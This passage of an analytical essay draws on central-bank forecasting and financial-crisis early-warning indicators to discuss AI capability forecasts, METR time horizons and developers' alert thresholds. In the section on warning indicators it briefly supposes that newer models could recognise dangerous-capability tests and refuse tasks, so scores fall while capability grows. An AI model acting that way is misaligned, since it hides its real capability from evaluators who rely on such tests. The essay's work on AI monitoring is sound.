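One forecast in the same survey went out of date almost at once. The panel predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. About 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months had therefore appeared within 18 days.

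The panel seems to have relied on an old trend. METR originally estimated that horizons double every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April grows to 3.4 hours by the end of December, almost exactly the experts' median. At the four-month doubling time that METR had estimated earlier in 2026 for recent models, it grows to 6.4 hours. The comparison is rough because METR's doubling times are for a 50% success rate, and the match could be a coincidence.

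The panel's longer-range forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon to become as likely as not by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even the seven-month trend would reach eight hours in September 2027.

### A forecaster who revises every quarter

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to publish revised forecasts every quarter. The milestones it forecasts have changed over time. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that the company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI.

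| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | That median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The project's forecasts get slightly shorter; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

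The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the November one. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call this very unexpected, and warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

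All three revisions in 2026 moved the forecast dates earlier, just as the Fed staff's three revisions all raised the inflation forecast. Some of the shift could come from a change of definition. Since August the forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas the project's earlier documents implied some allowance for a deliberate slowdown. The authors had given that allowance little thought, so the effect is probably small.

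The August forecast also contained two judgements of the kind Bernanke warns about. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the gain in speed from AI coding tools was doubling about every three and a half months. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly in deference to other researchers. Eli Lifland lengthened the model's timeline to allow for unknown problems, because a similar adjustment to an earlier model had turned out well. Both adjustments were reasonable and moved the forecast later, but three months afterwards the project moved it earlier.

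Kokotajlo had also become somewhat more confident in August because three methods of extrapolation gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The project has overpredicted too. In February 2026, Eli Lifland put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the project raised to 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. The August grading left out some older predictions, so the figures aren't fully comparable. By August the scenario's biggest numerical miss was public attention to AI, which, according to the survey the project used, had not risen as predicted. China also had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

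### Did AI forecasts move in one direction?

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* collects public forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they generally moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

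Slow revision would produce such runs, but so would a few large pieces of news that every forecaster read. If twenty people react to the same model release, their reactions are closer to one observation than to twenty.

Forecast dates are also hard to test. Suppose an event is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, so the median date is five years away. If a year passes without the event, the median date moves half a year later, although the forecaster has learned only that it hasn't happened yet. This effect may explain some of the drift towards later dates in 2025. The move to earlier dates in 2026 goes against this effect, so it is better evidence that forecasters had underestimated the pace.

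Probabilities for a fixed event by a fixed date avoid this problem. An efficient forecaster's probability has an expected change of zero, because the small decline when nothing happens balances the jump to 100% when the event occurs. A monitoring body could therefore ask the same dated questions every quarter and keep every answer. Nordhaus's test uses only the revisions, so the body could start checking for slow revision long before anyone knew when AGI would arrive. It could regress errors on revisions only after the outcomes were known.

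### Responding to a run of revisions

No published source appears to explain what an AI monitoring body should do when it keeps revising its forecasts in the same direction, so these suggestions are inferences from the inflation record.

A reasonable rule would be to order a fresh forecast after three revisions in the same direction. Any three revisions of an efficient forecast would trigger this rule by chance about a quarter of the time, which is acceptable if a false alarm only takes a few days' work. The people who make the fresh forecast should not start from the old one, and ideally should not see it until they have finished. If the two forecasts are close, the body has a good reason to keep the old one; otherwise it has to decide which assumption explains the gap.

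Forecasters should also state what readings each forecast implies for the next few months. If the Fed staff had compared the July lull with the 0.1% a month that their forecast required, they would have seen that the July reading missed their forecast instead of taking it as support. The expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026 also implied gradual growth, so METR's May reading was a reason to ask the question again immediately.

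The monitoring body should be more reluctant to extrapolate its own revisions automatically. Extrapolating would have helped central banks in 2021, but AI forecasters who had done it at the end of 2025 would have pushed their dates even later, just before the news that led them to move those dates earlier.

Waiting for proof that forecasts are revised too slowly can have more lasting consequences in AI than in central banking. The Fed could still raise interest rates after it recognised its mistake, and inflation came down. But once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies. So when AI forecasts have repeatedly moved to earlier dates, it makes sense to bring forward modest preparations, such as building tests and agreeing on safeguards, before there is statistical proof that the forecasts were revised too slowly.

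## Choosing indicators and setting warning thresholds

A warning system consists of an indicator and a threshold at which somebody has to act. Economists have built such systems for banking and currency crises since the 1990s and tested them against dozens of real crises. AI developers have to set similar thresholds without a comparable record to test them against.

### The signals method

Graciela Kaminsky, Carmen Reinhart and their colleagues developed the best-known approach. The analyst chooses an indicator, such as share prices, and a threshold for it. Each month in which the indicator is beyond the threshold counts as a signal. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, read a signal as a warning that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. Every past month then belongs in one of four groups:

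| | A crisis follows in time | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A: good signal | B: false alarm |
| **No signal** | C: missed warning | D: correct silence |

The noise-to-signal ratio divides the rate of signals in quiet times by the rate before crises:

$$n = \frac{B/(B+D)}{A/(A+C)}$$

An indicator with a ratio of 1 signals as often in quiet times as before crises, so it is useless. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more crises, so the analyst tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one that best balances the two errors.

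Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, applied the method to 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises. Here are some of their results for banking crises:

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises called | Chance of a crisis after a signal | Change from the usual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.35 | 52% | 24.0% | +14.1 points |
| Share prices | 0.46 | 76% | 23.4% | +11.2 |
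| Gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates | 0.73 | 100% | 15.6% | +3.7 |
| Domestic credit relative to GDP | 0.89 | 46% | 10.9% | +1.1 |
| Imports | 1.75 | 64% | 6.0% | −4.1 |

The interest rate gap signalled before every banking crisis for which there was data, but it also signalled so often in quiet times that a signal raised the chance of a crisis by less than four percentage points. The real exchange rate signalled before only half the crises, but its signals were far more informative.

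Currency crises were easier to predict than banking crises. After a warning signal from the real exchange rate, the chance of a currency crisis rose by 35 percentage points, to 62%. Banking crises were rarer, so there were fewer patterns to find, and it is harder to say when trouble at banks becomes a crisis.

The measure that regulators care about most may not give the best warning. Reinhart and colleagues report a study of banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela by Liliana Rojas-Suarez. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, a standard measure of a bank's safety, gave warning of only 7% of the problems and had a noise-to-signal ratio of 2.86, where lower is better. The spread between banks' lending and deposit rates gave warning of 73%, with a ratio of 0.28. AI laws use training compute for their thresholds, but their use of it is not evidence that compute gives good warning.

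The method has a mixed record on crises that occurred after it was developed. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work* found that it did fairly well at anticipating some of the 1997 and 1998 crises but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, these included many false alarms and an inability to predict exact timing.

### How often an alarm is right

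The chance of a crisis after a signal depends on the noise-to-signal ratio *n* and on how common crises are. If a crisis follows in a share *p* of all periods, then

$$P(\text{crisis} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{p}{p + n(1-p)}$$

For the real exchange rate, *n* is 0.35 and *p* is 9.9%, which gives the 24% in the table.

Suppose an alarm catches 80% of events and sounds in 10% of quiet quarters, and events occur in 5% of quarters. Over 1,000 quarters there are 50 events, and the alarm catches 40 of them. It also sounds in 95 of the 950 quiet quarters, so it is right 40 of the 135 times it sounds, or about 30%.

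An alarm can be useful even if 70% of its warnings are false. For example, it might raise the estimated chance of an event from 5% to 30% when it sounds and lower it to about 1% when it doesn't. Responding to a warning is then worthwhile if it costs less than 30% of the loss it would prevent.

The share of crises that an alarm caught is different from the chance that an alarm is right, though people often confuse the two. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann warn readers about this in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*. If an indicator crossed its threshold before 66% of crises, a crisis is not necessarily 66% likely when the indicator crosses it again.

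### Missed crises and false alarms

Lowering the hypothetical alarm's threshold might let it catch 90% of events while sounding in 20% of quarters without one. Over 1,000 quarters, it would catch five more events and raise 95 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if missing an event does more harm than 19 false alarms.

The noise-to-signal ratio does not weigh the harm from a missed event against the harm from a false alarm. It is 0.125 for the stricter threshold and 0.22 for the looser one, so an analyst who minimises the ratio will choose the stricter one even if a missed event would be a thousand times as bad. Minimising the ratio can even lead to a threshold so strict that the alarm almost never sounds.

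Aldasoro and colleagues would ideally use policymakers' own view of the trade-off, but they note that there is too little experience to estimate the costs and benefits precisely. They therefore choose the threshold with the lowest ratio among those that catch at least two-thirds of crises, a conventional minimum. *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises* (Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine, 2020) examines how an indicator's performance changes with the weight given to each kind of error.

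The same trade-off applies to dangerous AI capabilities, where a miss could lead to thousands of deaths. A developer should decide how it will respond to an alarm before setting the threshold, because the response determines how many false alarms it can tolerate. If a false alarm only means a week of extra testing, the developer should accept many of them. If every alarm halts development for months, the developer needs a stricter threshold, or it will soon start looking for reasons to ignore the alarm.

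### The credit-to-GDP gap

The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, publishes the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of private credit to GDP, minus that ratio's long-run trend. Credit tends to grow faster than the economy as a financial system develops, so analysts look for a rise above the trend. Mehta borrows from this indicator in a proposed index of AI capability growth.

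The trend comes from a Hodrick-Prescott filter. If *c* is the credit ratio, the filter chooses the trend μ that minimises

$$\sum_t (c_t-\mu_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \left[(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)-(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})\right]^2$$

The first sum penalises gaps between the trend and the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. The BIS sets λ at 400,000, which makes the slope change very slowly.

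Aldasoro and colleagues tested the gap on 30 banking crises. The gap rose above nine percentage points within the three years before 80% of the crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.257. They also used a score that covers every possible threshold. It can be read as the chance that the gap was higher in a random pre-crisis quarter than in a random quiet one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the gap scored between 0.75 and 0.81 at every horizon from one quarter to three years.

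In Britain, the gap was above nine before the crises of 1991 and 2007, so a threshold of nine would have caught both. Raising it by less than three points, to just above 11.5, would have meant missing the 2007 crisis. Two crises are far too few to set a threshold, so the BIS uses the same threshold for every country. That gives it more crises to learn from but ignores differences between national financial systems.

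As a rule of thumb, a crisis followed about half the time an indicator crossed its threshold, though Aldasoro and colleagues caution that this figure depends heavily on the sample. The gap's false alarm rate was about 21% (0.257 times 80%). By the formula above, half of its signals are correct only if about a fifth of all quarters are followed by a crisis within three years. If only 5% of quarters are, about one signal in six is correct. These estimates are approximate because the 80% is a share of crises and the 21% is a share of quarters.

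Credit did much worse in the earlier study by Reinhart and colleagues, with a ratio of 0.89. The two studies measured credit differently and covered different countries and years. It is therefore hard to judge from an indicator's name how well it will work.

### Is the gap reliable in real time?

A regulator has to estimate the trend before knowing what credit will do next. If a country's credit ratio jumps from 100 to 110 and the trend stands at 101, the gap is nine and the regulator gets a warning. If the ratio then stays high for a decade, the filter's trend estimate for that same quarter will rise, perhaps to 107, and the gap will shrink to three. If credit collapses instead, the trend estimate will fall and the gap will grow. The best estimate of today's gap therefore depends on whether the boom will end, which is what the regulator wants to find out.

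*The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) measured the problem for the United States by comparing gap estimates from 63 successive versions of the data with estimates that used the full record. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself and came almost entirely from re-estimating the trend rather than from corrections to the data. In late 2001 and mid-2003, the real-time gap was high enough to trigger extra capital requirements for banks, but the final gap was not. Edge and Meisenzahl calculate that imposing those requirements would have been a further drag on the economy after the 2001 recession.

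This is a good reason not to treat the real-time gap as a measurement of excess credit. But it doesn't refute the gap's record as a warning, because Aldasoro and colleagues used only past data to calculate the trend at each date. Their 80% therefore already includes the errors that Edge and Meisenzahl found, apart from the small part due to data revisions. Whether the 2003 signal was false is also debatable, because a banking crisis began in the United States four years later. Aldasoro and colleagues count signals that early as false alarms, but note that some correctly identify growing weakness.

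Other economists are similarly divided. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept many of the criticisms but think some rest on a misunderstanding of the indicator's role. Giese, Andersen and colleagues found that the gap gave good advance warning of past banking trouble in Britain, but they say this doesn't guarantee future success. Quast is concerned that a regulator that keeps revising the indicator may lose credibility and struggle to justify its earlier decisions. Using almost 150 years of data from 15 countries, Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, also found that a much lower value of the smoothing parameter λ works best.

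An AI indicator defined as a departure from trend would have the same difficulty, probably to a greater degree, because analysts disagree about the trend in AI progress. A fixed level, such as success on a given laboratory task, requires no estimate of a trend.

A good warning indicator should also keep signalling until the crisis arrives. House prices are informative about two years before a banking crisis, but then their growth slows or reverses, and a regulator can't tell whether the danger is passing or about to arrive. Scores on dangerous-capability tests could mislead in the same way if newer models recognise the tests and refuse more of the tasks, because the scores would fall while the capability grew.

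### Combining indicators

House prices are more useful when combined with debt indicators. Aldasoro and colleagues required both a high debt indicator and a house-price boom at some point in the previous three years before counting a warning. For the debt service ratio, which compares interest and repayments with income, this cut the noise-to-signal ratio from 0.22 to 0.12. For the credit gap, it cut the noise-to-signal ratio from 0.26 to 0.21, but the share of crises caught also fell, from 80% to 68%.

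The effect depends on whether the analyst requires both signals or either one. These are the results for two copies of the invented alarm, assuming that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Events caught | Quiet quarters with an alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Both must sound | 64% | 1% | 77% |
| Either may sound | 96% | 19% | 21% |

In practice, indicators share some of their errors, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A second biology benchmark built from similar questions might add very little to the first. A laboratory trial with human participants would add more, because its errors can have different causes.

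The "either" rule suits a response that takes little effort, such as a closer look, and the "both" rule suits one that takes a lot. The BIS gets a similar result by giving each indicator two thresholds. A credit gap of nine turns the country's entry red, and a gap of four turns it amber. The amber threshold catches at least 90% of crises but produces more false alarms.

### Alert thresholds for AI models

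An alert threshold for AI is a capability level set below the dangerous one, to give notice before a model becomes dangerous. In their published frameworks, developers often use cheaper tests to give this notice. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment. A developer can run them from cheapest to most expensive, moving to the next only if the last one can't show that the model is safe, so each test serves as an alert for the next.

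METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, sets out the alerts more formally. The developer picks benchmark scores well below those of human experts and of the best models of early 2024. Under the "either" rule, if a model reaches any one of these scores, the developer must test it more thoroughly.

In the template, METR also asks developers to publish two scores for each danger threshold. The first is low enough that any model scoring below it almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. The gap between them is a safety margin that outsiders can inspect. METR leaves the scores for developers to fill in.

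Such scores go out of date quickly. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biological laboratory protocols, the template lists 38% for an average expert, 33% for OpenAI's o1 and 20% for GPT-4o. An alert set well below the expert score would probably now be on permanently at any leading developer, so it would give no advance warning. METR meant these levels only for developers far from the frontier.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) to base alerts on the smaller skills that a dangerous capability requires, instead of on scores. Apollo would arrange these precursory capabilities in zones leading up to a red line. Developers would report each one as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, to government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which would alert their counterparts abroad.

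If a skill is necessary for a model to be dangerous in a particular way, an alert triggered by that skill will never miss the danger. But the skill may appear years before the danger, or without any danger following. Reading scientific papers is necessary for much biological work, and every current model can do it. The interest rate gap that signalled every banking crisis had the same weakness. Good precursors therefore have to be rare as well as necessary. Experts may also be wrong about which skills are necessary. For example, a model that can't guide a novice through a difficult laboratory step might suggest buying the product of that step instead.

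### How much notice an alert gives

If a capability grows exponentially, the notice depends on the ratio of the danger threshold to the alert threshold and on the doubling time *D*:

$$\text{notice} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{danger threshold}}{\text{alert threshold}}\right)$$

An alert set at a quarter of the danger threshold is two doublings below it. That gives 14 months' notice if the indicator doubles every seven months, but only seven months' notice if the doubling time falls to three and a half months.

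Periodic testing uses up some of this time. METR's template calls for thorough tests whenever a model has four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. If a model crosses the alert level just after a test and the compute rule doesn't trigger another one sooner, the change may go unnoticed for six months.

| Doubling time | Notice from an alert at a quarter | Left after a six-month wait | Notice from an alert at a sixteenth |
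|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 8 months | 28 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 2 months | 16 months |
| 3.5 months | 7 months | 1 month | 14 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | None | 12 months |

If progress becomes twice as fast, the warning time left after the wait falls from eight months to one. METR estimates that time horizons have been doubling every three to four months for recent models, so alerts that seemed to give ample warning when the doubling time was seven months may now give almost none.

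A developer could restore 14 months' notice by moving the alert from a quarter of the danger threshold to a sixteenth. A better method is to estimate how many months the safeguards will take to build and set the alert level to give that much notice. The right level depends on the pace of progress, and a change of pace can take most of a year to detect, so it is safer to base the alert on the fastest plausible pace than on the latest estimate.

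The formula also assumes smooth growth, but capability rises in steps, one model at a time. If a new model is four times as capable as the last, it can pass the alert and danger thresholds at once. METR's template deals with this by requiring a written argument, before each larger round of training, that the next model won't pass a danger threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party has to approve the argument. This could give warning of even a large jump, but it relies on forecasts of what more training will produce, which have often been too low.

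### Calibrating without past catastrophes

Even with 30 crises to learn from, the BIS could not measure an indicator's success rate precisely. If an indicator catches 24 of the 30, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because many of the crises were part of the 2007–09 global crisis and the BIS chose the threshold using the same data.

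AI monitoring has no sample of past catastrophes. Analysts can use quiet periods to count how often an alarm sounds when nothing follows. But they can't estimate what share of catastrophes the alarm would catch, and they know little about how common catastrophes are. Sixteen quarters without one would be compatible with any chance up to about 17% a quarter. The false-alarm calculation therefore uses one number from data and two assumptions.

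Analysts can calibrate an alarm on intermediate events, which are less serious than a catastrophe and happen more often. For example, a developer might look at the benchmark scores of models that succeed in a simulated attack, then set the alert at the lowest of those scores. This method assumes that the intermediate events have the same causes as the catastrophe.

Reinhart and colleagues' results allow a rough check of that assumption in finance. Currency crises were three times as common in their data as banking crises, so an analyst with too few banking crises to study might have calibrated on currency crises. The rankings of 15 indicators for the two kinds of crisis correlate at about 0.6, and the real exchange rate and share prices came first and second in both. But bank deposits, a moderately useful indicator of banking crises, were worse than useless for currency crises, so the analyst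 would have discarded them. Currency crises would therefore have helped the analyst find the best indicators of banking crises, but not judge the rest reliably.

With simulated attacks, developers don't have to guess which skills are bottlenecks, but they need many participants. If 10% of novices complete a task without AI, a trial needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%, and about 680 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 15%. A small trial that finds no effect may therefore have missed a dangerous one. Developers also have to make the simulation safe, which makes it less realistic.

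**Near misses.** Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in show what AI agents do outside a test. To turn a count of near misses into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst has to assume how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there are eight near misses a year, a ratio of ten to one implies a catastrophe every 15 months on average, while a ratio of a thousand to one implies one every 125 years. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth. The count also rises when companies look harder for near misses, even if no more of them occur.

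Near misses can also create false confidence, as happened when America came through financial shocks unharmed before 2008. Investigators should ask what stopped each incident. A near miss is partly good news if a safeguard worked as designed, but if somebody happened to notice in time, it was closer to a catastrophe than the damage suggests.

**Expert judgement.** Experts can consider dangers that have never occurred, but basing a threshold on their advice means assuming that they know which skills matter and how close models are to having them. Biosecurity experts were about five years too slow on one such question, so leaving a margin for late recognition seems wise. If experts predicted the results of upcoming trials, others could check their record, though predicting trials well would not prove that they have good judgement about attacks.

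None of the three can replace a record of real events, but their weaknesses differ, so agreement between them is worth more than further evidence of one kind. I would put most weight on intermediate events, because researchers can deliberately produce more of them. I would use near misses mainly to identify kinds of failure that the tests have left out.

### From a warning to a response

By July 2021, Fed staff judged that inflation was more likely to exceed their forecast than to fall short of it. The Fed first raised interest rates eight months later, in March 2022, but borrowing costs began to rise earlier because investors expected the increase. Peneva and colleagues report that by the March meeting, the yield on two-year government debt had risen about 1.5 percentage points since September.

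Policymakers may have considered the warning but decided to wait. The staff's central forecast still had inflation falling, and raising rates too early could have put people out of work. But nobody had agreed in advance what to do when the staff judged the risks to be on the high side, so policymakers faced the same choice as before the warning.

In the example above, the warning comes seven months before the danger threshold. A developer that also took eight months to start responding would start a month after passing the threshold, and would still need time to build safeguards. Stopping skilled hackers from stealing a model, for example, may require changes to buildings, hardware and staff access.

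### Pre-agreed responses and discretion

Agreeing on the response beforehand saves time debating it later. It also means people decide before they know what they would have to give up. When an alert goes off, an AI company probably has an expensive new model ready to sell and rivals close behind, which is a bad time to decide how cautious to be. It is also easier for outsiders to check whether a company kept a specific promise than to show that it used its judgement badly.

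One argument for discretion is that alarms are often wrong. For example, a strict rule based on the credit gap would have restricted American lending during a weak recovery. Rules also depend on past patterns, which may not hold, and they can't cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing them. A company facing a severe automatic penalty also has a reason to keep its scores just below the threshold.

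Bank regulators have mostly settled on combining a formula with judgment. The international Basel III rules use the credit gap as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. Bundesbank and BaFin's *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer in Germany* (2015) calls the approach "guided discretion". A formula based on the gap gives a starting figure, and officials consider house prices, private debt and other evidence before deciding.

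According to the Frontier Model Forum, some AI developers' frameworks specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a danger threshold, while others call for a second assessment of the remaining risk. Companies can rewrite even specific commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

The frequency of false alarms suggests separating responses by how disruptive they are. Retesting a model, telling an outside evaluator and limiting staff access cause little disruption and are easy to undo, so they can follow automatically from a sensitive alert that is wrong most of the time. Halting development is far more disruptive, and people should be able to weigh other evidence first. They need a deadline, however, and a rule for what happens if they haven't decided by then. For the Fed in 2021, not deciding left interest rates unchanged. Under METR's template, a developer that can't confirm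 within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities has to stop further frontier development.

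## Scenarios, fan charts and the communication of uncertainty

A single central forecast doesn't show how bad things could get, which matters when deciding whether to act on a warning. Central banks show this mainly with fan charts and scenarios. A fan chart gives a range of outcomes and the probability of each part of the range. A scenario is a forecast made under different assumptions from the central forecast, usually without a probability. Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to replace fan charts with scenarios, but a scenario can be far too mild, as Fed staff found in 2021.

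### How the Bank of England made its fan charts

The Bank began publishing fan charts in February 1996. Each showed the most likely path of inflation, growth or unemployment over three years, surrounded by coloured bands that widened with time. The Bank expected the outcome to fall within the central band 30% of the time and within the whole fan 90% of the time.

According to Bernanke, staff first based the bands on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004 rather than on a model, giving less weight to errors from 2020. Committee members could then widen or narrow the fan, which they rarely did, or make it lopsided, which they did more often. These judgements carried over from one forecast to the next.

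To draw a lopsided fan, the Bank joined two halves of bell curves with different spreads. If the spread is σ₁ below the most likely outcome (the mode) and σ₂ above it, then

$$\text{mean} - \text{mode} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,(\sigma_2 - \sigma_1) \approx 0.8\,(\sigma_2 - \sigma_1)$$

If the spread is 1 point below the most likely inflation figure (the mode) and 1.5 points above it, the mean forecast is 0.4 points higher than the mode, and inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding the mode. The Bank published both the mean and the mode.

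### Why Bernanke wanted to drop them

Bernanke found little data or analysis behind the committee's adjustments to the fan charts, so the charts gave "a false sense of precision". They were also inconsistent with one another, because the committee did not systematically adjust them together. A greater risk of high inflation, for example, should change the outlook for unemployment. Adjusting them together properly would take hundreds of simulations. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts, and the media rarely showed them.

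He instead proposed a regular section on uncertainty that would cover the Bank's record of forecast errors, an analysis of recent ones and the main risks. The Bank would stop publishing mean forecasts and describe the balance of risks in words.

The inflation surge also showed that a fan chart built from past errors can't prepare anyone for errors several times as large. The Bank's August 2021 forecast for late 2022 was 8.2 points too low. To just reach the outcome, a symmetric 90% fan would have needed a typical error of about five points, but one-year-ahead forecasts in 2015–19 had an RMSE of only 0.64 points.

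### Four uses for scenarios

Bernanke lists four things that scenarios can do:

1. Compare policies, by forecasting the economy under different paths for interest rates.
2. Show how much damage a shock would do, such as a jump in energy prices.
3. Show how a policy would work out if the committee is wrong about the economy, for example about how strongly interest rates affect spending.
4. Explain past errors, by rerunning an old forecast with different assumptions or without a particular judgement.

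The Bank had occasionally published scenarios before, on oil prices and labour supply in 2015 and on energy prices and persistent inflation in 2021 and 2022, and it has since begun to use them more. None of the earlier scenarios showed the interest rate path the committee would choose in response. Bernanke would ideally include that path, because a scenario without a policy response overstates the damage.

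### The critics

Several economists in Aikman and Barwell's collection defended fan charts or doubted that scenarios would do better. David Aikman, a former Bank economist, asked how anyone could hold the committee to account for its scenarios. Over a long period, people can check whether outcomes fell within a fan chart's bands as often as the Bank said they would, and the Bank used to do this routinely. But people can't test a scenario in which energy prices double and inflation reaches 6% unless energy prices do double.

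This is a real loss, although comparing fan charts with outcomes is a weak check. If 90% bands are accurate, about four in forty outcomes should fall outside them. Even with forty independent forecasts, a standard test has only about an even chance of detecting a 90% band that actually covers 80% of outcomes. Forty quarterly forecasts take ten years to collect, and they are not independent because neighbouring forecasts share many of the same shocks.

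Charles Goodhart, who served on the first Monetary Policy Committee, argued that choosing among a huge number of possible scenarios is "even more ad hoc than the fan chart". He also expected the public to ignore the scenarios and look only at the central forecast, as it had with fan charts. He had considered publishing an even number of scenarios with no central forecast, but thought the outcry would make that politically impossible.

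Kate Barker, another former committee member, distinguished three kinds of uncertainty: about how a known shock will play out, about a known future event such as an election, and about shocks nobody has thought of. Fan charts mix all three, and scenarios can separate them. But she thought a better-designed fan would be more useful than scenarios for the first kind, where the outcome could fall anywhere along a range. She helped widen the fans during the financial crisis, and recalled that it never seemed appropriate to say the committee had become less uncertain.

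Goodhart's objection is the most serious, because a committee that is free to choose its scenarios can choose comfortable ones. Aikman suggested instead searching model simulations for the shocks that would cause the committee the most difficulty. But an unnamed economist quoted in the collection pointed out that the same judgements about the economy would have driven policy however the Bank had presented its forecasts.

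### Can scenarios have probabilities?

Michael Grady, who once produced the Bank's forecast, proposed that staff attach probabilities to several scenarios and that the committee weight them to reach a central forecast. Richard Barwell objected that scenarios can't locate the mean, which he thinks policy should be based on, and that any exact scenario is very unlikely to happen.

Both objections lose much of their force if each scenario stands for a range of outcomes and the ranges cover every possibility. Here is an invented set for inflation in two years' time:

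| Range | Scenario that represents it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 3% to 6% | 4% | 25% |
| Above 6% | 8% | 15% |

The mean is 0.60 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 8 = 3.4%, well above the 2% in the most likely scenario. The forecast can also be scored with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each range's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for the range that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. This forecast scores 0.245 if inflation ends up below 3% and 1.145 if it ends up above 6%. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each range a probability of one third would score 0.667 in either case.

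The 15% may have no better basis than the skew that Bernanke criticised. But people can check a run of probabilities against outcomes, even if the probabilities are poor, which they can't do with "risks are to the upside". Probabilities work best for outcomes on a single scale, such as inflation. They work much less well for AI scenarios that combine capability, regulation and geopolitics, because real events will match parts of several scenarios. They are also unnecessary for Bernanke's first and fourth uses, where the aim is to work out what would follow from an assumption, not how likely the assumption is.

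### The Fed's adverse scenario of March 2021

Fed staff considered the possibility that inflation would be higher than they expected. In December 2020 they included a scenario in which the pandemic's mix of supply and demand pressures was larger than they had assumed. In March 2021 they included a more severe one, with much greater inflationary pressure and unanchored long-run expectations, in which they projected total inflation of 2.4% at the end of 2022. Peneva and colleagues report that it was actually 6%, and say the staff were "insufficiently aggressive" in designing their scenarios.

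The staff's central forecast had core inflation at around 2%, and the adverse scenario was only about 0.4 points higher. Actual core inflation was about four points above the central forecast, so the scenario had the direction right but underestimated the size by a factor of roughly ten. One of the scenario's two causes also did not occur, because long-run expectations stayed fairly well anchored.

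A likely reason for the mild result is that the model barely responds to harsher inputs. If lowering unemployment by one percentage point adds only 0.2 points to inflation (an illustrative figure), lowering it by five points adds only one point. Bernanke's third use, changing the model's assumptions as well as its inputs, would have been the more useful exercise.

### Is a scenario severe enough?

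No published source appears to offer a test for this, but the Fed's experience suggests three checks:

- **Ordinary error.** The scenario should be further from the central forecast than routine errors would explain. A reasonable minimum is 1.64 times the RMSE, which normally distributed errors exceed in the bad direction one time in twenty.
- **The long record.** It should be about as bad as the worst comparable case in several decades or several countries.
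- **The decision.** It should be bad enough that the current plan would fail.

The March 2021 scenario fails all three checks. On the first, using the Bank of England's calm-year RMSE of 0.64 as a rough stand-in for the Fed's, the minimum distance is 1.05 points. The scenario was only 0.4 points above the forecast, and inflation would exceed that about 27% of the time even in a calm period. On the second, inflation in 2021 and 2022 reached levels last seen in the early 1980s, so a fifty-year record already included inflation that high. On the third, the Fed was by then aiming for inflation moderately above 2%, so 2.4% was arguably what it wanted.

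The first check isn't enough by itself, because a scenario of 3.1% would have passed it despite being only about half the eventual rate.

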